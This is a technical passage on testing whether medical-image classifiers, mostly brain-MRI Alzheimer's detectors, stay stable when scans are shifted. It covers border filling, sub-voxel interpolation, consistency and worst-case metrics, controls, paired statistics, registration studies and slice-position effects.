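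Very small shifts matter too. Mirhakimi and colleagues added random rounding errors to three registration programs, to imitate the effect of changing computers or updating software, and registered each of 100 scans ten times. The position varied by a median of 0.05 mm in one program, 0.07 mm in another, and hardly at all in the third, but in several cases it varied by more than 1 mm. A network that changes its diagnosis after a 1 mm shift could therefore diagnose some patients differently after a software update.

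The tester should state every distance in millimetres, because "five slices" means 5 mm if the slices are 1 mm apart and 30 mm if they are 6 mm apart. *Structured Spectral Graph Representation Learning for Multi-label Abnormality Analysis from 3D CT* (2025) describes its shifts as 5 to 30 slices, which readers can interpret only if they know the spacing. The report should also give the voxel size, because subsampling inside the network depends on voxels, not millimetres. Tests of slice position should also state the coordinate system. *ACPC-MAP* (Selvaraj, Bartels and colleagues, 2026) notes that the origin of the MNI template is 3.5 mm above that of the older Talairach atlas, so "the slice at height zero" can mean two different slices.

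Finally, the shifts should go both ways along each axis. Kauderer-Abrams (2018), in *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, mapped how much a network's output changed for every shift that kept a handwritten digit inside the frame. In most of the maps, the output changed more for shifts in some directions than in others, a difference that an average over all directions would have hidden.

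### Filling the empty border

Shifting an image to the right leaves an empty strip on the left. The tester has to fill that strip, and the fill becomes part of the network's input.

Zeros are the usual fill for photographs, where zero means black. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) fills the strip this way. In medical images, zero often means something else. On the standard CT scale, air is about −1,000 and water is 0, so a strip of zeros looks like a slab of water beside the patient. The CT test mentioned above avoids this by using the minimum value. In an MRI scan rescaled to a mean of zero, a strip of zeros has average brightness and appears as a grey band against a darker background. The right fill value is the background's value at that point in the pipeline.

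Wrapping the image around matches the conditions of the theorems about cyclic shifts, so it is a good way to check that an architecture does what its designers claim. It doesn't simulate a change in the patient's position well, because in a whole-head scan it can put a slice of neck above the skull.

The most realistic option is to start with a scan larger than the network's input and move the crop window, so that real tissue enters at the border, as it would in the clinic. *Shift Variance in Scene Text Detection* (2022), which tests software that finds writing in photographs, moves a window of width W by up to r pixels either way, which requires an image W + 2r pixels wide and gives 2r + 1 different crops. By the same calculation, a network that takes a 182 mm cube would need a field of view of 222 mm along each axis for shifts of ±20 mm. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant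 and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) also uses this method on photographs, with shifts of up to 32 pixels.

The choice makes no difference for a skull-stripped brain with a wide enough margin, provided the fill matches the background.

### Whole voxels and fractions of a voxel

Moving an image by a whole number of voxels only relabels the values, but a fractional shift also blurs it. With linear interpolation, a shift by a fraction a of a voxel gives

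y[n] = (1 − a) · x[n] + a · x[n+1].

Suppose x alternates between +1 and −1, the finest detail the grid can hold. Then y alternates between +(1 − 2a) and −(1 − 2a). A quarter-voxel shift halves the amplitude of this detail, a half-voxel shift removes it, and a whole-voxel shift preserves it. If a tester plots accuracy against shift distance in quarter-voxel steps, the blur alone may therefore make the curve dip midway between whole-voxel shifts.

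Other forms of interpolation lose less detail. Cubic splines use a larger neighbourhood of voxels than linear interpolation, and *Robustness of magnetic resonance radiomic features to pixel size resampling and interpolation* notes that they tend to keep more fine detail. *Critical factors in achieving fine‐scale functional MRI* first puts the data on a grid twice as fine, which reduces blur by shortening the distance over which values are interpolated. *Enhancing the Detection of BOLD Signal in fMRI* makes half-voxel shifts in the scanner's raw frequency data by multiplying each frequency by a phase. This moves each wave without changing its strength, so in principle it causes no blur. However, it wraps the image around at the edges, and on a skull-stripped scan it can also leave ripples near the sharp edge of the mask.

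Testing only whole-voxel shifts would miss a weakness to fractional shifts. When Michaeli and Soudry switched from a grid of whole-pixel shifts to one of half-pixel shifts, the worst-case accuracy of their smaller network with adaptive sampling fell from 68.4% to 62.9%. The alias-free version lost only 0.4 points.

The test should also include every whole-pixel shift. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues used a four-pixel pooling window, so a test at only 0, 4 and 8 pixels would have measured accuracy only at its peaks.

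### The scores

Let n be the number of patients, yᵢ the true diagnosis of patient i, ŷᵢ(s) the network's diagnosis after a shift of s, and pᵢ(s) its predicted probability of disease. Let 1[…] be 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

**Accuracy as a function of shift** is

A(s) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ(s) = yᵢ].

A plot of performance against the shift s shows how far a scan can move before performance drops, but not whether the same patients are classified correctly at each position.

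**Consistency** is

C(s) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ(s) = ŷᵢ(0)].

The share of predictions that stay the same, C(s), doesn't depend on the true diagnosis, so it can be measured on scans without labels. Accuracy cannot rise or fall by more than 1 − C(s), so if 98% of predictions stay the same, accuracy changes by at most two percentage points.

Published consistency figures are not always comparable. Shifman and Weiss compare each shifted image with the original, as in the formula above, whereas Zhang compares two random shifts of the same image. If a network classifies a patient as ill at 80% of positions, including the original one, the first method gives a consistency of 80% and the second gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. The wording can also be misleading, as in Michaeli and colleagues, who describe consistency as the percentage of predictions that changed but clearly report the percentage that did not.

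**Change in predicted probability** can reveal a problem before any diagnosis flips:

D(s) = (1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ(s) − pᵢ(0)|.

It helps to report the signed average change in probability as well as the average absolute change. If a shift lowers everyone's probability by 0.1, both averages have a size of 0.1. If it raises half of them and lowers the other half by that amount, the signed average is zero. AUC misses the first pattern. *From CNNs to Shift-Invariant Twin Models Based on Complex Wavelets* (2022) measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q) over the classes, where p and q are the probabilities before and after the shift. This measure gives more weight to changes near certainty. With two classes, a drop from 0.99 to 0.89 scores about four times as much as one from 0.55 to 0.45, although only the second crosses a cut-off of 0.5.

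The size of the change can also be set against the size of the shift. Sundaramoorthi and Wang (2019), in *Translation Insensitive CNNs*, call a network translation insensitive if some constant C satisfies

|F(shifted image) − F(image)| ≤ C · |s|

for every shift s, where F is the network's output. If the output were a probability and C were 0.02 per millimetre, a patient 0.1 above the cut-off would be safe from any shift of less than 5 mm. They prove that such a constant exists for a network with smooth filters. For a single layer, however, their formula for it grows with the number of pixels, so the guarantee may be too loose to use. A tester can estimate the slope from the measured changes instead, but that is not a guarantee, since the output may change faster between the tested positions.

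**Worst-case accuracy** over a set of shifts S is

W = (1/n) Σᵢ min over s in S of 1[ŷᵢ(s) = yᵢ].

A patient counts as a success only if the network is right at every position. Shifman and Weiss use a similar measure but compare each prediction with the network's original prediction, so a patient who gets the same wrong diagnosis at every position counts as a success in their version and a failure in this one.

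Adding positions can only lower W, so W is hard to interpret without the full list of shifts. Moving in 1 mm steps from −10 to +10 mm along three axes gives 21³ = 9,261 positions per patient, or almost two million runs of the network for 200 patients. Moving along one axis at a time needs only 61 positions, to which the tester can add a random sample of diagonal shifts. A random sample alone may overestimate the network's robustness. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) found that ordinary image classifiers did reasonably well on random shifts and rotations, but much worse on the worst ones found by a grid search.

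**Probabilistic robustness** asks how often a patient's prediction survives, instead of whether it ever fails. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, describe it as the probability that the prediction remains unchanged under a random perturbation. For shifts, this is

Rᵢ = Pr(ŷᵢ(s) = ŷᵢ(0)), with s drawn at random from a stated distribution.

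Their own formula compares the prediction with the true label instead. The two versions agree if the original prediction was right, so a tester only needs to say which one they used for the figures.

A natural choice is to draw shifts from the measured distribution of head positions. Suppose one head in ten is more than 8 mm out of place, and a patient's diagnosis changes only beyond that distance. Then Rᵢ is 90%, but a worst-case test with a range of ±10 mm would count the same patient as a failure. I think Rᵢ is more informative about everyday use, while the worst-case test is more cautious, since rare positions do occur in a busy clinic.

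A mean Rᵢ of 90% across patients could come from every patient's diagnosis changing at one position in ten, or from a tenth of patients having diagnoses that change at almost every position. The share of patients whose Rᵢ is above, say, 95% distinguishes these cases.

### An example with 200 patients

Suppose a network classifies 200 people as ill or healthy from medical images, before and after each image is shifted by 4 mm. It classifies 180 of them correctly each time.

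| | Correct after the shift | Wrong after the shift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before the shift | 168 | 12 | 180 |
| Wrong before the shift | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Accuracy is 90% at both positions, so a report that gave only accuracy would show no effect. But 24 people received a different diagnosis. Consistency is (168 + 8)/200 = 88%, because the eight people who were wrong both times kept the same label. Only 168 people, or 84%, were correct at both positions, and this is the worst-case accuracy over these two positions. (With three or more diagnoses, the eight could also have moved from one wrong label to another, and consistency could be as low as 84%.)

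The table doesn't show which way the diagnoses changed. Suppose 100 of the people are ill and 100 are healthy, and the shift lowers everyone's predicted probability. Twelve ill people who had been diagnosed correctly fall below the cut-off and are now missed, while twelve healthy people who had been false alarms are now classified correctly. If sensitivity was 93% and specificity 87% before the shift, they would become 81% and 99%. Accuracy and balanced accuracy would both stay at 90%, but the number of missed patients would rise from 7 to 19.

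### Controls

Shifting an image may change its sharpness and what lies at its border, as well as its position. Controls change one of these at a time.

To separate the effect of blur from that of movement, the tester can compare two images interpolated in the same way. *The utility of multi-stack alignment and 3D longitudinal image registration* does something similar with repeated bone scans, comparing results when both scans are interpolated with results when only the moved scan is. In a shift test, the tester can move one copy half a voxel left and another half a voxel right. Both are equally blurred, and away from the border they differ only by a shift of one whole voxel. A second control moves the image half a voxel and then back, which returns it to its original place but leaves it blurrier than a single half-voxel shift would. If the diagnosis stays the same, blur is unlikely to explain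 a change after the single shift.

To check whether content lost at the border explains a drop in accuracy, the tester can leave the image in place and blank out the strip that the shift would have pushed out of view. The tester can also add a wide margin before shifting, so that nothing is lost. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* did this with a black margin and accuracy still dropped, so lost content could not explain the drop.

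Another control applies the same shifts to a network trained on shifted images. If that network classifies the shifted images correctly, the evidence was still in the image and the original network failed to use it. If both fail, the shift may have removed essential evidence. Kauderer-Abrams made this comparison with two training sets of the same size. One had 50,000 centred digits, and the other had four shifted copies of each of 12,500 digits. Every network trained on shifted digits was less sensitive to shifts than every network trained on centred digits, whatever their architecture. However, the test digits closely resembled the training digits, and Azulay and Weiss would expect such training to work best in that situation.

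The diseased region must also stay in view. *Shift Variance in Scene Text Detection* leaves out any photograph in which any of the tested shifts would cut off some of the text. For brain scans, the tester can outline the hippocampus and leave out any scan in which a tested shift would cut off part of it. If the network reads a single slice, the tester can check that the slice still passes through the hippocampus after each shift. The same patients must be left out at every distance. Otherwise, accuracy may change from one distance to the next because the patients differ. The report should give the number of patients left out, because a clinic would still have to diagnose them.

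If the shift comes before registration, one more control is to run registration twice on the unshifted scan. Any change in the diagnosis between the two runs comes from the registration software, not the shift.

### Paired statistics

Each patient appears both before and after the shift, so the statistics should compare patients with themselves. McNemar's test does this for accuracy. It ignores everyone whose result stayed the same and asks whether the rest changed equally often in each direction. If b people turn wrong and c turn right, the test statistic is

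(b − c)² / (b + c).

In the example above, b and c are both 12, so the statistic is zero. This correctly reflects the unchanged accuracy, but it does not mean that the shift had no effect. The tester can also apply the test to the diagnoses. If all 24 changes were from ill to healthy, as in the second version of the example, a split that uneven would arise by chance about once in eight million tries.

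Pairing also makes the test more sensitive. Suppose the shift changed the classifier's predictions from right to wrong for 18 people and from wrong to right for 6, so accuracy fell from 90% to 84%. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.02. A test that treated the two sets of results as coming from different people would give 0.07, and the tester might conclude that the shift had no effect.

For changes in probability, the tester can use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether rises and falls balance. The radiotherapy study used this test and found statistically significant changes within each model as the perturbations grew. In one model, though, the similarity between predicted and correct images fell only from about 0.75 to 0.74 as the shift grew from 3 to 5 mm. A significant change can be too small to matter, so the tester should report the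 effect size with the p-value. If the tester tries 20 distances, about one test will come out significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so the tester should choose one main distance in advance or correct for the number of tests.

Scores also need a margin of error. With 200 patients, a consistency of 88% has a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 92%. For more complicated scores, the tester can resample by drawing 200 patients at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculating the score. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

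Each draw must select a patient, with all of that patient's visits and shifts, rather than individual images. Testing 200 people at 21 positions gives 4,200 predictions, but they aren't independent because they come from only 200 people. Repeat visits cause the same problem. Kanakaraj and colleagues had almost three sessions per person, and if results from the same person had a correlation of 0.8, the 948 sessions would carry about as much information as 376 independent ones.

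### A compact protocol

| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Fix the network, the cut-off, the main distance and the main score before the test | Choosing the most striking result afterwards |
| Shift raw scans to test the pipeline, and registered scans to test the network | Crediting the network with what registration did |
| Set the range from measured head positions or registration errors, and state it in millimetres with the voxel size | Treating 5 mm and 30 mm as the same shift |
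| Test every whole voxel in both directions along each axis, then add half-voxel steps | Testing only the distances at which the network happens to do well |
| Crop from a larger scan, or fill the border with the true background value | Measuring the response to an artificial band |
| Keep the same patients throughout, with the diseased region in view at every shift | Counting lost evidence as instability |
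| Repeat the test with blur alone, with a blanked border alone, and with a network trained on shifts | Blaming position for a change in sharpness or content |
| Report accuracy, sensitivity, specificity, consistency, signed change in probability and worst-case accuracy | Missing changes that cancel out |
| Use paired tests and resample whole patients | Treating many images of one person as many people |

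## Moving the whole head: registration and translation in brain classifiers

### What registration corrects and what it leaves

If a pipeline includes registration, the network's input contains only the displacement that registration did not remove. Linear registration applies one correction to the whole brain, so it can't raise a hippocampus that sits slightly low or shrink ventricles that are larger than the template's. Nonlinear registration can do both, but it also hides some of the atrophy. If the warp were perfect, the only remaining evidence of shrinkage would be the record of how much the software stretched or squeezed each part.

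Linear registration also fails fairly often. Fonov, Dadar and Collins (2022), in *DARQ*, used 64,476 registrations from seven linear procedures run on 9,693 brain scans. A human rater looked at slices of each result with the template's outline drawn on top, and rejected 15.5% of them. When the same rater looked at 1,000 of the results again, they gave the same verdict 93% of the time.

To express these judgments as distances, Fonov and colleagues averaged all the accepted transformations of each scan and treated the average as correct. For each registration, they then measured the largest distance from that average within a box around the brain. This largest error averaged 6.0 mm for accepted registrations and 25.2 mm for rejected ones. (The paper's discussion gives slightly higher figures, 6.6 and 28.1 mm.) Because these figures describe the worst point, 6 mm overstates the typical error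 across the brain. However, the method would miss any error shared by all seven procedures, because the average would contain it too.

Between 60% and almost 100% of registrations succeed, depending on the program and the dataset. Fonov and colleagues note that the success rate is lower for brains with strong atrophy when the software was developed on young, healthy people. The scans most likely to reach a dementia classifier misaligned therefore belong to people who have the disease. If researchers drop the failed scans, they lose some of their most severe cases.

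DARQ is a neural network that replaces the rater by classifying each registration as good enough or not. Its input is three slices through the middle of the registered scan and the same slices of the template. On an equal mix of good and bad registrations, its output matched the rater's judgment 89% of the time, and it detected 85% of the failures. On 1,200 scans of people with multiple sclerosis, from a study not used in training, it matched 96.1% of the time and detected 95.5% of the failures. Even with a detection rate of 85%, such a check would cut the share of failures among accepted scans from 15.5% to about 3%.

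The failures that DARQ missed were mostly moderate. Their largest errors averaged 12.2 mm, compared with 27.6 mm for the failures it caught. A shift test for a pipeline with this kind of check should therefore go somewhat beyond 12 mm.

Versions of DARQ trained on artificially displaced scans did worse than versions trained on real registration failures, so random displacements probably imitate the errors of registration software imperfectly. A real error often combines a small rotation with a small error in scale, and the rater might accept this but reject a pure translation of the same size.

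### The same network with and without registration

In *MRI Image Registration Considerably Improves CNN-Based Disease Classification* (2021), Klingenberg and Stark measured how much registration helps a convolutional network detect Alzheimer's disease. They prepared the same ADNI data with linear registration, with nonlinear registration, and with no registration, only padding and cropping to the required size. Either kind of registration raised balanced accuracy by about 6 to 7 percentage points over none, equivalent to about 12 to 14 more correct classifications in a test with 100 patients and 100 healthy people.

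Klingenberg and Stark found no significant difference between linear and nonlinear registration. Nonlinear registration aligns brains better but also removes some evidence of disease. Perhaps these effects roughly cancel out, or perhaps neither matters much to a network of this kind. Performance depended strongly on which participants were in the training and test sets, even though the sets were carefully matched for age and sex. Klingenberg and Stark suggest that some people are easier to classify because Alzheimer's disease takes different forms and progresses at different speeds. A gap of a few points between two studies with different participants may therefore mean very little.

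Klingenberg and Stark compared networks trained under different conditions, and the network without registration was trained on heads in many positions. Its accuracy was 6 to 7 points lower, which shows that atrophy is harder to learn from a limited number of scans when every head lies differently. The gap does not measure how much displacing a head harms a trained classifier. If Azulay and Weiss are right about centred training images, a network trained only on registered scans should do even worse on unregistered ones.

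The direct test would be to run the network trained on linearly registered scans on the unregistered scans of the same test patients. That would still not isolate the effect of position, because linear registration also removes differences in tilt and head size. Isolating it would require shifting the registered scans by known distances. The loss from a 4 mm shift could well be smaller than 6 points, because unregistered heads often differ in position by more than 10 mm.

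Ramon-Julvez, Hernandez and Mayordomo, in *Analysis of the Influence of Diffeomorphic Normalization*, found much less benefit from registration. They trained one network design on several versions of the same ADNI scans to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease. Median accuracy was 88% without registration, 89% with linear registration, and between 84% and 89% with five nonlinear methods.

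Registration probably mattered so little here because the network also received demographic, cognitive and genetic data. The same system separated Alzheimer's patients from healthy people with 100% accuracy, which would be remarkable for scans alone. Doctors diagnose Alzheimer's partly from cognitive tests, so the test scores may account for most of that accuracy. If so, misaligned scans would reduce it only slightly.

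Registration may have improved sensitivity, which was 81% without registration, 88% with linear registration and 97% with one of the nonlinear methods. But the data included only 179 people who progressed, spread over ten rounds of testing, so one or two people could change a round's sensitivity by several points.

Gamal, Elattar and Selim (2022), in *Does Deep Learning Require Image Registration for Early Prediction of Alzheimer's Disease?*, recommend leaving registration out. In three experiments on ADNI data, their best result for telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people was an AUC of 94.62% (reported p = 0.027), which they got with augmentation and no registration.

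This need not contradict Klingenberg and Stark. If unregistered scans are harder to learn from because there are too few examples of each position, augmentation should close some of the gap by supplying more. But a fair test of whether registration is unnecessary would compare augmentation alone with augmentation plus registration, since beating registration without augmentation would mainly show that augmentation works.

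### Shifted images in the training set

Turrisi, Verri and Barla (2024), in *Deep learning-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, looked at augmentation more closely. They used 550 ADNI scans, 243 of them from people with Alzheimer's disease, and made extra training images by zooming, shifting and rotating the originals. They compared three recipes:

- **A:** one extra copy of each scan, with all three changes applied together.
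- **B:** three extra copies, each with only one of the changes.
- **C:** three extra copies, each with all three changes applied together.

They combined each recipe with five networks, which had 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 convolutional layers. Each of the 15 resulting models went through seven rounds of cross-validation with ten random starting points. Accuracy differed by up to 10 percentage points between the best and worst combinations.

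Part of that difference comes from augmentation. B and C produce the same number of images, but B gave higher accuracy at every depth, significantly so in the three deepest networks. A and C apply the same kind of change and performed about equally in the deeper networks, even though C produces three times as many extra images. How the changes were combined therefore seems to have mattered more than the number of images.

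Depth had a separate effect on accuracy, which was highest at an intermediate number of layers under every recipe. The differences between depths were significant for recipes A and B. With recipe B, accuracy was 4.2 points higher with eight layers than with four. Turrisi and colleagues added layers without adding pooling, so all five networks reduce the resolution of the scan by the same factor. The gain from eight layers is therefore unlikely to come from less aliasing.

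The best model, with eight layers and recipe B, reached 87.2% on the validation data and 82.0% on the test data. On 80 scans from stronger magnets (3 tesla instead of 1.5), it reached 71%.

Turrisi and colleagues suggest that applying the changes separately helps a network become invariant to each of them. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they left the validation and test scans in their original positions. Separate changes might instead help because an image with only one change stays closer to a real scan, which makes it better training material for a test on unaltered scans. They mention that training without augmentation gave substantially worse results, but they didn't try shifts without zoom and rotation or report how much of the improvement came from shifts.

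### Translation and consistency on chest X-rays

Kim and Ryu (2024), in *Analyzing to discover origins of CNNs and ViT architectures in medical images*, shifted the inputs of trained networks, using chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. They measured consistency between two random shifts of each image. No shift removed more than 7% of the image, which allows about 16 pixels along one axis, or about 8 along both, for an image 224 pixels wide.

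They tested two convolutional networks, two vision transformers and two hybrids that combine convolution with attention. Each network classified each of five findings separately as present or absent.

| Network | Type | Enlarged heart | Fluid in the lungs | Consolidation | Collapsed lung tissue | Fluid around the lungs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
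| DenseNet201 | Convolutional | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| DeiT Small | Transformer | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Swin Tiny | Transformer | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| CoAtNet-0 | Hybrid | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| MaxViT Tiny | Hybrid | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Oh and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that convolutional networks are the most consistent, which they credit to pooling layers. Average consistency is 0.895 for the hybrids, 0.889 for the convolutional networks and 0.869 for the transformers. Most of the margins of error are between 0.02 and 0.04, so the first two can't be ranked. The transformers' lower average comes entirely from DeiT, since Swin was slightly more consistent than either convolutional network. DeiT encodes each patch's absolute position in the image, whereas Swin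 uses the distance between patches. This difference may explain some of the gap between the two models.

For a typical network in the table, about one in nine classifications changed between the two positions. These were yes-or-no decisions, so a medical classifier can be unstable even with only two possible answers. The percentage may differ for skull-stripped brain images, because shifting them usually cuts nothing off at the border.

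### Is position worth keeping?

The location of a structure can help to identify it, and in aligned brain scans the hippocampus is always in nearly the same place. Eitel and Weygandt (2020), in *Harnessing spatial homogeneity of neuroimaging data*, designed a network that uses this consistency. Its early layers use ordinary shared filters, while its later layers divide the brain into regions and learn separate filters for each one, so the filters near the hippocampus can specialise in what atrophy looks like there. They claim that these region-specific layers learn faster and from fewer scans, and evaluated them on classifying sex and detecting Alzheimer's disease and multiple sclerosis.

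The drawback of using different filters for each region is that a shift moves some tissue under filters meant for the neighbouring region. If the regions were 40 mm wide, a 4 mm shift would move a tenth of each region's tissue this way, and a failed registration that was 12 mm out would move nearly a third.

Oh and colleagues make the related argument that invariance matters less for X-ray findings that always occur in the same place. They gave transformers more weight for three such findings and convolutional networks more weight for the other two. This raised the AUC from 0.668 to 0.670, which is too little to support the argument.

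Roberts, John and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Vision Transformer for Efficient Tokenization with Limited Data*, provide better evidence on both sides. Their transformer describes the image as a sum of fixed patterns, instead of cutting it into patches, and takes the strength of each pattern as its input. In most versions each pattern is tied to particular coordinates, so the method works best when the same coordinate falls on the same anatomy in everyone. They cropped their volumetric brain scans around the centre instead of registering them, and relied on people lying in the scanner in much the same way.

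They compared this model with a convolutional network that ends in global average pooling, which makes it depend much less on absolute position. The first two columns of results give the AUC for telling men's brains from women's (higher is better). The last two give the average error, in years, in estimating a person's age (lower is better).

| Scans in the sample | Sex, fixed patterns | Sex, convolutional | Age error, fixed patterns | Age error, convolutional |
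|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.697 | 0.540 | 7.64 | 9.04 |
| 50 | 0.685 | 0.621 | 7.05 | 7.95 |
| 100 | 0.748 | 0.670 | 6.20 | 6.63 |
| 200 | 0.776 | 0.720 | 5.88 | 6.11 |
| 566 (sex) or 1,000 (age) | 0.845 | 0.898 | 5.23 | 5.20 |

Features tied to position helped when scans were scarce, and the advantage disappeared as the sample grew, roughly as Eitel and Weygandt would predict. The comparison isn't clean, since the two models also differ in size and in how much they have to learn from scratch. Access to position is apparently not enough if the network must first learn how to use it. An ordinary patch-based transformer also has that access, but with 25 scans it scored only 0.508 on sex classification, no better than guessing.

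To test the case for invariance, Roberts and colleagues built artificial images that each contained two objects, which the network had to classify as close together or far apart. In the training images, close pairs were always on the left and distant pairs on the right. In the test images, the sides were swapped. Position was therefore a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the network is supposed to detect.

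One model was an ordinary patch-based transformer, and the other was their own version, which ignores position. It describes the image as a sum of waves and keeps the strength of each wave but discards its phase, which records where the crests fall. A cyclic shift changes only the phases, so the model's input stays exactly the same. Discarding the phase has to be a nonlinear step. A weighted sum of pixels gives the same result for every shift of every image only if all the weights are equal, and then it measures only average brightness.

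They trained each model 100 times on 10,000 images. The version without phase failed to learn the task in 20 runs, while the ordinary transformer always learned it. In the 80 runs where both learned the task, the version without phase classified every test image correctly. The ordinary transformer averaged 38.8% accuracy and did worse than guessing in 55 of the 80 runs.

The perfect score is expected, because a model that has learned the task and can't detect a shift has to pass this test. The ordinary transformer scored 38.8% because it often relied on position, even though the distance between the objects was just as reliable in training. A brain scan classifier could also come to rely on position if registration fails more often in people with atrophy, since a displaced brain would then be weak evidence of disease. That classifier might lose accuracy as soon as the clinic installed better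 registration software.

Ignoring position this way makes predictions from real scans less accurate. In the age task, Roberts and colleagues divided each brain into 64 blocks and compared descriptions that kept or discarded the phase within each block. Across four models and five sample sizes, discarding the phase increased the error in 19 of the 20 comparisons, 11 of them significantly, and by as much as 1.58 years.

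But phase also records how the structures inside a block are arranged relative to one another, so this method discards that arrangement along with the position of the head. The convolutional network in the table keeps the arrangement, and with 1,000 scans it estimated age as well as the model tied to fixed coordinates. Much of the loss in accuracy may therefore come from how a network achieves invariance, at least when there are enough scans to train it. With only a few dozen scans, fixed coordinates had a clear advantage, which is a good reason to register the scans in a study of that size and check every one for failures.

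## Changes of slice position

A through-plane shift replaces a single-slice classifier's input with a different cross-section of the brain, so architectures that cope with sideways shifts don't protect against it. The harm depends on how much of the diseased region the new cross-section still contains.

### What the neighbouring slice contains

A simple model shows how quickly the evidence disappears. Treat the hippocampus as an ellipsoid that measures 20 mm from bottom to top, and aim an axial slice at its middle. If the slice is z mm too high or too low, the area of hippocampus it cuts through is 1 − (z/10)² of the largest cross-section. A slice of thickness t averages this over its thickness, which gives

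1 − (z² + t²/12)/100

as long as the slice doesn't extend past the top or bottom of the hippocampus.

Slice thickness also affects how many voxels contain both hippocampus and its surroundings. This mixing is called the partial volume effect. The last two columns of the table give the share of voxels touching the hippocampus that are mixed because its surface slopes through the slice. These figures exclude mixing within the plane.

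| Slice offset | Area in view, 1 mm slice | Area in view, 5 mm slice | Mixed voxels, 1 mm slice | Mixed voxels, 5 mm slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 100% | 98% | under 1% | 6% |
| 2 mm | 96% | 94% | 4% | 20% |
| 4 mm | 84% | 82% | 9% | 41% |
| 6 mm | 64% | 62% | 17% | 68% |
| 8 mm | 36% | 34% | 37% | 100% |
| 10 mm | 2% | 11% | 100% | 100% |

Shifting the slice by the first 2 mm reduces the area by only four points, but shifting it from 6 to 8 mm reduces it by 28. Slice thickness hardly changes the area until the slice reaches the edge of the hippocampus. It has a much larger effect on the border, which a network needs to judge size. At a shift of 4 mm, about two in five hippocampal voxels in the thick slice are only partly hippocampus, compared with one in eleven in the thin slice.

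An offset can also look like disease. If Alzheimer's has shrunk the largest cross-section of a hippocampus by a fifth, a healthy hippocampus looks equally small in a thin slice 4.5 mm off centre. Landmarks were still about 4 mm out of place on average after linear registration (counting all directions together), so vertical offsets of a few millimetres are probably common even in pipelines that register their scans. A network could estimate the slice's height from the rest of the image and correct for it, but it would need training slices at different heights to learn this.

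Errors in the slice number add to the problem when slices are thick. Taking the next slice by mistake moves the input by 1 mm in a thin-slice scan, which leaves 99% of the area in view, but by 5 mm in a 5 mm scan, which leaves 73%.

Tilting the head towards one shoulder also puts the two hippocampi at different heights. They lie roughly 50 mm apart, so a tilt of five degrees raises one 50 × sin 5° = 4.4 mm above the other. If the slice is also 4 mm off centre, it passes 6.2 mm from the middle of one hippocampus and 1.8 mm from the middle of the other. It then contains 62% of the largest cross-section on one side and 97% on the other, and this difference looks like atrophy in one half of the brain. In coronal slices, which run from ear to ear, turning the head to the left or right has the same effect. Choosing another slice number can't correct this, so the software has to rotate the volume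 and slice it again.

The real hippocampus is curved and slopes downwards towards the front, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Partial volume is a bigger problem in positron emission tomography (PET), which can map the brain's use of glucose but has lower resolution than MRI. In *Multi-slice representational learning of convolutional neural network for Alzheimer’s disease classification*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020) expected their PET classifier to rely on the region around the hippocampus, but heatmaps showed that the best network relied on the posterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline towards the back of the brain. They suspect that partial volume blurred the hippocampal region too much. However, glucose use in the posterior cingulate falls early in Alzheimer's disease, so the network may have found a stronger signal there.

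### A separate model at each position

Kim and colleagues took coronal slices 1.5 mm thick every 4.5 mm and compared networks for the different positions. At the best position, accuracy was 88.3% on ADNI scans and 82.8% on scans of about 150 people from their own hospital. At the worst position, the heatmap highlighted an area outside the brain.

Mohsin and Abdulameer (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of 2D MRI Slice Orientation and Location*, made a similar comparison with MRI in all three orientations. They divided each of 3,495 ADNI scans into 15 equal segments along each axis and kept the middle nine. From each segment they selected the slice with the highest entropy, a measure of how varied a set of values is. To calculate a slice's entropy, they ran the slice through a network pretrained on photographs, computed −Σ p log p for each feature map (where p is the share of values in each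 intensity range), and averaged the results. They then trained and tested a small convolutional network on the selected slices from each segment.

The table gives accuracy in telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. The segments run from top to bottom for axial slices, from back to front for coronal slices, and from left to right for sagittal slices.

| Segment | Axial | Coronal | Sagittal |
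|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92.5% | 89.4% | 92.5% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| 6 | 89.0% | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| 7 | 92.5% | 91.2% | 94.3% |
| 8 | 94.3% | 95.6% | 84.6% |
| 9 | 97.4% | 94.3% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 93.8% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| 11 | 93.0% | 89.0% | 95.6% |
| 12 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 89.0% |
| Average | 93.2% | 93.1% | 92.2% |

In the sagittal column, accuracy partly follows the anatomy. It is lowest in the table at segment 8, the middle of the brain, where a sagittal slice passes between the two hippocampi. Accuracy is highest two segments to either side.

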